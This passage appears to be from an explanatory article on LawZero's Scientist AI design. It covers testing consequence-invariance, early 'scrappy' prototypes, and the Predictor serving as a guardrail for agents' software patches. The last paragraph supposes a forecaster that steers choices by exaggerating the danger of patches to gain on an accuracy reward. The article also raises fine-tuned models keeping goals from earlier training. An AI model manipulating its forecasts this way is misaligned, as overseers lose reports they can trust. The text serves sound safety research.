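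Questioning a finished model can't establish that it is consequence-invariant. To show that it isn't, a tester has to find a rearrangement of equally likely futures that changes its answers, and failing to find one proves little. Bengio's team agrees that the property is hard to test or certify from a model's behaviour. An auditor can more easily inspect the training code for forbidden signals, but the team hasn't yet worked out exactly how the absence of such signals relates to the mathematical definition.

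### From requirements to a working system

The July paper describes what a Scientist AI must satisfy but leaves parts of the design open, including the algorithm that would convert ordinary text into attributed statements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions" and says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

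Before the paper appeared, Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the first version would be a "scrappy system" to which the mathematics probably wouldn't apply, but he expected it to be useful as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. Early demonstrations may use smaller models or fine-tune existing ones, whereas the full design is trained from scratch. A fine-tuned language model could retain goals from its earlier training, so its good behaviour would be only indirect evidence about the full design.

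The problem with conditional forecasts also arises when the Predictor serves as a guardrail. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding program then decides whether to allow it. With an ordinary accuracy reward, a forecaster could again gain by steering the choice, in this case by exaggerating the danger of patches whose effects are hard to predict. A Predictor trained as LawZero intends would gain nothing from this, but the incentive would return if a company later chose between Predictors by their accuracy on the patches it had installed.
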